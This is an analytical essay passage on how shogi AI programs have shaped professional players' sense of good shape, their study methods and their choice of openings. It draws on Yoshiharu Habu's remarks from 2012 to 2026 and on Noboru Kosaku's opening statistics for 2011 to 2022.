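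The sense of beauty is more central to his account, because telling good shape from bad at a glance is largely an aesthetic judgment. Habu believes programs are changing this sense: as players see more of the moves that software suggests, they come to accept formations they would once have found ugly. When Kenichiro Yamanishi, the electronics executive in the discussion, asked whether players understand why such moves are good, Habu said they probably don't really understand. He added that people wouldn't find some moves in a hundred years of thinking, and that players adopt what they can.

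The best objection to relying on beauty is that it may be little more than familiarity. Professionals learn good shape from one another's games, so they all tend to overlook the same moves, and no opponent exploits the oversight. Ito (2013), in *The Thought Process of a Professional Go Player who Studies 9x9 Go*, supports this with the case of a professional who studied 9x9 Go with a program. The professional found the program surprisingly weak in the endgame, but earlier in the game it played good moves that humans overlook, and he or she began to build research on them.

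Habu in effect answers that the sense of beauty can be retrained, but this meets only part of the objection. If players retrain it on moves whose merits they don't understand, they may come to find a move beautiful merely because a program recommends it, and programs make mistakes too. Habu himself said in a documentary translated by Radel (2018), in *Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation*, that programs are strong but that people shouldn't take them as absolutely correct.

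Players still need the sense of beauty, because without some such filter a person could hardly read three moves ahead, let alone ten. But it can mislead them when the right answer depends purely on calculation. In *「控室から悲鳴が！」“AI級の藤井聡太”ですら…なぜ“19手詰め”を見落とすのか？* ("Why does even Fujii miss a 19-move mate?"), Noboru Tamaru writes about the feeling that "there is no mate here", which can stop a player from looking for one. The feeling is usually right and saves a lot of time. Tamaru discusses a game in which Habu was suddenly mated, and another in which Fujii spent all his remaining time on a move that missed a forced win. The players analysing that game in a nearby room saw it at once and cried out.

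## Learning when game records and programs are available to all

A player's intuition depends on the positions he or she has studied, and by 2012 professionals could all study the same ones. In his column that June, Habu described a database of about 80,000 games, which he could search by player, opening or date. He mostly looked up recent games, but he also read many by Kōzō Masuda, a postwar champion, and was shocked to find a modern sense of speed in games from the 1940s and 1950s. Habu guessed that Masuda had been 30 or 40 years ahead of his time, and that nobody then could tell what he was doing.

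Habu wrote that information gains "thickness" with quantity. With more games to analyse, he found it easier to see the whole picture, and deciding which games mattered sometimes put his own thoughts in order. But more games also mean more near-identical positions that differ by a single pawn, and these confuse his memory. If players store positions as large chunks, as Ito and colleagues concluded from their memory experiments, the confusion is easy to explain, because both positions match the same chunk and the pawn that distinguishes them isn't part of it. A player can check the position in a database at home, but not during a game.

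Even the 80,000 games in the database cover little of shogi. If players had only two sensible choices at each turn, there would be 131,072 ways to play the first 17 moves, which is more than the number of recorded games. Professionals follow the same popular lines, so the records go much deeper there, but they run out quickly when someone tries something else.

Habu had also noticed a gap in the game records. A new idea used to appear in an official game and someone would find an answer, so a later reader could follow the exchange. By 2012 players were settling some ideas in private study before anyone had tried them in an official game. He thought this was acceptable for the players, but it left the records incomplete, and he wanted some other way to preserve the steps. He concluded that what counted was how individually a person selects from all this information and digests what is essential.

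### The highway and the traffic jam

Habu's best-known image for learning is a highway that ends in a traffic jam, and it is older than the column. *Highway of Knowledge*, a page of online notes, traces the image to Mochio Umeda's *Web Evolution Theory*, a Japanese bestseller of 2006. In the image, information technology has built the highway, which lets anyone quickly reach a level that most people once couldn't. The notes explain the traffic jam as an inflation of knowledge, in which the middle group moves up.

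The jam occurs because shogi is a competition. Suppose 100 trainees compete for four professional places, and all of them learn the standard openings in half the time it used to take. They are all stronger, but there are still only four places, and knowing the openings no longer gives anyone an advantage. A trainee needs something the others don't have, and the highway can't provide it because everyone can use it.

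In 2006 the highway consisted of databases and the internet. Strong programs later added to it. In 2018 the Government of Japan publicized *Shogi Wars*, an app in which a player who is stuck can press a button to have the AI play the next five moves. People were playing more than 250,000 games a day on it, and professionals used it to study the moves of Ponanza and other programs.

### Knowing a move, understanding it and finding it

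Shiba and Noda explain that a shogi program takes a position and returns a recommended move and an evaluation. A player who remembers the recommendation knows what to play in that position, but may not understand why the move is good or be able to find such a move without the program.

The difference matters when an opponent leaves the prepared line. Suppose a player has memorized a line in which the program recommends jumping a knight forward on move 31, giving up a pawn. The jump works because the enemy king is still in the centre, where the knight's next jump will give check. But on move 30 the opponent moves the king one square to the side instead of making the expected reply.

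A player who has only memorized the move may jump anyway and lose the pawn for nothing. One who understood it knows that the jump depended on the king's position and no longer works. That rules out a bad move, but to find a good one, the player still has to read and judge the new position alone, and perhaps notice that the opponent's king move left a silver undefended.

Opponents often depart from a prepared line. If an opponent makes the expected reply nine times out of ten, the chance of still being in that line after ten replies is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

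Finding a move and understanding it don't always go together. Strong players often find a move by intuition and struggle to explain it, while a commentator may explain well a move that he or she would never have found. People can also make up a plausible reason for whatever a program recommends. Changing the position helps expose this, because a player with the wrong reason will probably misjudge the effect of the change.

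Fujii's teacher, Masataka Sugimoto, reportedly avoided telling him which moves to play. Yoshitomi Kimura (2023), in *杉本昌隆八段の指導法* ("Masataka Sugimoto's teaching method"), a column for Japan's civil engineering society, gives the reasoning: a pupil who hears the answer understands that move but loses the chance to think of others, and so never surpasses the teacher. A player who checks the program's choice at once loses the same chance. But programs are stronger than any human teacher, so a pupil could surpass the teacher just by copying them well.

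Solving problems is a more direct way to train the ability to find moves. In "The game as communication", Fujii said that the sequences in mating problems, puzzles in which the solver must force checkmate, seldom carry over to real games. He thought the problems helped because he had to spend a long time on a difficult position, sometimes hours. Habu said that the exact position never comes up, but that someone who has absorbed many similar shapes can judge quickly and accurately whether there is a mate. Both explanations could be true, and in both the learner has worked out the answers.

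Memorized moves are still very useful. In 2018 Masayuki Toyoshima challenged Habu for the Kisei, a major title, after years of preparing with software. By move 42 of the first game, Toyoshima had used 11 minutes and Habu 53, according to the documentary that Radel translated. Toyoshima won. Preparation had saved him 42 minutes of thinking time, which he could use for positions he had not prepared.

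### Persistence, forgetting and the use of programs

According to Bungeishunju, the collection explores the origins of five strengths, including persistence. The first edition's English title, *Habu Yoshiharu goes the distance*, also refers to persistence. In the 2018 documentary, Habu connected lasting success with forgetting. He said that he soon forgets a game whether he has won or lost. He called the capacity to do this "forgetting power", and he believes that people who can't forget can't change.

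His remark was about results, so it doesn't contradict his wish in 2012 for an accurate record of positions. The remark may also apply to openings. In the same documentary, the professional Eiji Iijima said that a new strategy no longer lasted even a year. A player who had spent months learning one would soon have to stop relying on it.

In Business Insider Japan's *Shogi Master Yoshiharu Habu Reveals How Deep Learning Is Transforming the Game* (2020), Habu said that until a few years earlier, probably including the time of the 2015 collection, he had used software only as a calculator to confirm checkmates. By 2020 he was also looking up its evaluations of positions in games that interested him. He treated the numbers as probabilities because he had seen quite a few cases in which following the software for more than a dozen moves ended badly. He said that nobody yet had a method for learning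 from AI and that he expected one to take five to ten years.

### What professionals played from 2011 to 2022

Noboru Kosaku, a strong amateur who has long followed computer shogi, compiled the most detailed record of what programs changed. In *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* ("How the evolution of shogi AI affected the choice of openings in official games"), he used the Japan Shogi Association's database, and its own classification of openings, to count the openings played each season from April 2011 to March 2022. He then compared the counts with what programs played at their annual world championship.

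The main division is between static rook, in which a player leaves the rook on its starting file, and ranging rook, in which the player moves it to the centre or the other side early. When both players choose static rook, they may build a *yagura*, a fortress of golds and silvers. They may instead enter the side pawn capture, in which a rook makes a detour to take a pawn, or the double wing attack, in which both sides advance their rook pawns at once. The last two columns combine Kosaku's five kinds of ranging-rook game.

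| Season from April | Games | Yagura | Side pawn capture | Double wing attack | Ranging rook | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,379 | 212 | 284 | 118 | 1,233 | 52% |
| 2014 | 2,514 | 366 | 361 | 145 | 1,151 | 46% |
| 2015 | 2,577 | 346 | 420 | 147 | 1,089 | 42% |
| 2017 | 2,630 | 171 | 222 | 196 | 1,207 | 46% |
| 2018 | 2,728 | 127 | 169 | 249 | 1,221 | 45% |
| 2021 | 2,721 | 408 | 94 | 435 | 1,093 | 40% |

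Kosaku thinks programs had little influence on professionals' openings until about 2014, even though the programs were already winning matches. Most programs had learned from human games and so played human openings. In May 2015 Ponanza won the championship playing static rook in all seven games of the final league, and from then on the programs' influence gradually appears in Kosaku's figures. Habu's collection therefore came out just before the change.

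His best evidence concerns *gangi*, a formation from the Edo period that had fallen out of favour. It protects the king lightly but leaves it room to escape to either side. At a championship in May 2017, a version of Ponanza twice beat another program with it. Professionals used *gangi* in 23 games in the 2016 season and 120 in the next, mostly after that championship. The timing makes imitation very likely. Players also took up a castle named after the program Elmo, and several books about it appeared.

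The evidence for the larger trends is weaker because Kosaku compares counts over time and can't separate the programs' influence from fashion or the arrival of new players. The most awkward case is yagura, which had almost disappeared by 2018 but was more common in 2021 than at the start of the counts. Kosaku explains that players had revived the name more than the old opening. In a July 2021 title game, Watanabe built the yagura shape without moving his king into it, and Fujii attacked with his king still on its starting square. The old opening, in which both sides first built a full fortress, had become rare.

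Kosaku found that several strong programs took 100 to 200 points off a player's evaluation merely for moving the rook across to play ranging rook, and the strategy became much rarer in games between programs. He says that professionals did not noticeably give it up. His figures show its share of their games falling from 52 to 40 per cent, but about half of that fall came before April 2015, and he thinks programs had hardly any influence in that period. After that the share moved up and down without falling much. The true share was also somewhat higher, because the database had counted some ranging-rook games with an early exchange of bishops under another opening.

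Kosaku suggests that players have a reason to choose ranging rook even though programs rate it lower: its games last longer, which gives a player who is slightly behind more chances to recover. Such recoveries are possible because people nearly always make mistakes, which programs seldom do. To check whether the games are longer, Kosaku compared Fujii, who plays static rook, with Tatsuya Sugai, a leading ranging-rook player, and found that Sugai's games usually were. Since the difference might come from the players rather than the strategy, Kosaku also looked at Fujii alone. Fujii's games in which both sides chose static rook averaged about 105 moves in the 2021 season, while his games against ranging rook averaged about 120 over three seasons.

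This supports the claim about length, though it rests on only 33 games against ranging rook. To support the claim about recoveries directly, Kosaku would need to compare how often players who were 200 points behind went on to win in each kind of opening. Longer games also give both players more opportunities to make mistakes, which can bring the weaker side's chances closer to even but can't give it the advantage. The argument therefore explains why ranging rook puts a professional at only a small disadvantage, and players need another reason to choose it. Kosaku mentions that they find it reassuring because they are less likely to lose quickly.

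Fujii made a related point in January 2022, saying that an evaluation shows how easily an AI would win, which may differ from how easily a person would. Habu added that people feel fear when pieces close in on the king, so a position that a program rates at 80 per cent can feel much closer to the player. A single second-best move can also lower a rating from 90 per cent to 5.

### Habu on learning with AI in 2022 and 2026

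In the same dialogue, Habu said that most people use AI to make life easier, while shogi players learn from it to improve their own skill. He called Fujii part of the first generation to treat AI as an everyday thing. When the moderator asked Habu why he sometimes finds AI games lacking in beauty, he answered that programs choose the highest-rated move at each moment, so a run of 10 or 20 moves is accurate but shows no consistent plan. If he is right, a learner may also find it hard to work out the reasons for the moves.

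When Habu wrote his April 2026 essay, almost every professional was using AI in some way. He warned that even experienced players had become more likely to make mistakes once an opponent took them outside their preparation. To counter this, he recommended learning the logic around a move and the steps that led to it. He also suggested occasionally working without AI, by tackling unfamiliar positions or debating them with other people and making mistakes together.

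But Habu said he was not claiming that AI weakens human thinking. He thought someone who brings their own questions to a program may keep improving without a teacher, and that it was quite possible for such a person to learn in half a year what used to take five years. He gave no example or measurement to support this. For comparison, Kazuki Kimura said in 2018 that becoming a professional takes about ten years, and that it had taken him twelve.

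We can't tell from Fujii's career whether learning has become ten times faster. Habu started at six and turned professional at 15, and Fujii started at five and turned professional at 14, so both took about nine years. Fujii did most of that training before programs changed professional openings. Time to qualify is also a poor measure of how fast people learn, because a trainee has to beat others who have the same programs. Everyone could learn much faster and still take nine years to qualify, as in the traffic jam described earlier.

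Between 2012 and 2026, Habu continued to believe that information is worth little until a person has digested it, and he still cared about how players arrive at an idea as well as the idea itself. In 2012 he thought those steps were hidden by other people's private study, but by 2026 he thought they were hidden by the player's own reliance on a program. He also came to see the danger in the places where a player's preparation runs out, rather than at the end of the highway, where everyone knows the same things. He became more hopeful about what one person can learn alone. He was still experimenting with how to use AI himself, nearly six years after predicting that it would take five to ten years to find a method.

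Kosaku's figures have little bearing on Habu's worry about understanding. They show that professionals adopted programs' ideas, but they don't distinguish players who copied *gangi* from those who understood its purpose. Professionals still play ranging rook, which is some evidence that they don't simply obey the evaluations, though players can also ignore a program out of habit. A better test would take games from before and after 2015, find where each one left known play, and use a current program to measure how much the next ten moves lost. That point would be hard to locate because players keep their preparation private, and the gap Habu noticed in the records in 2012 has probably grown since.
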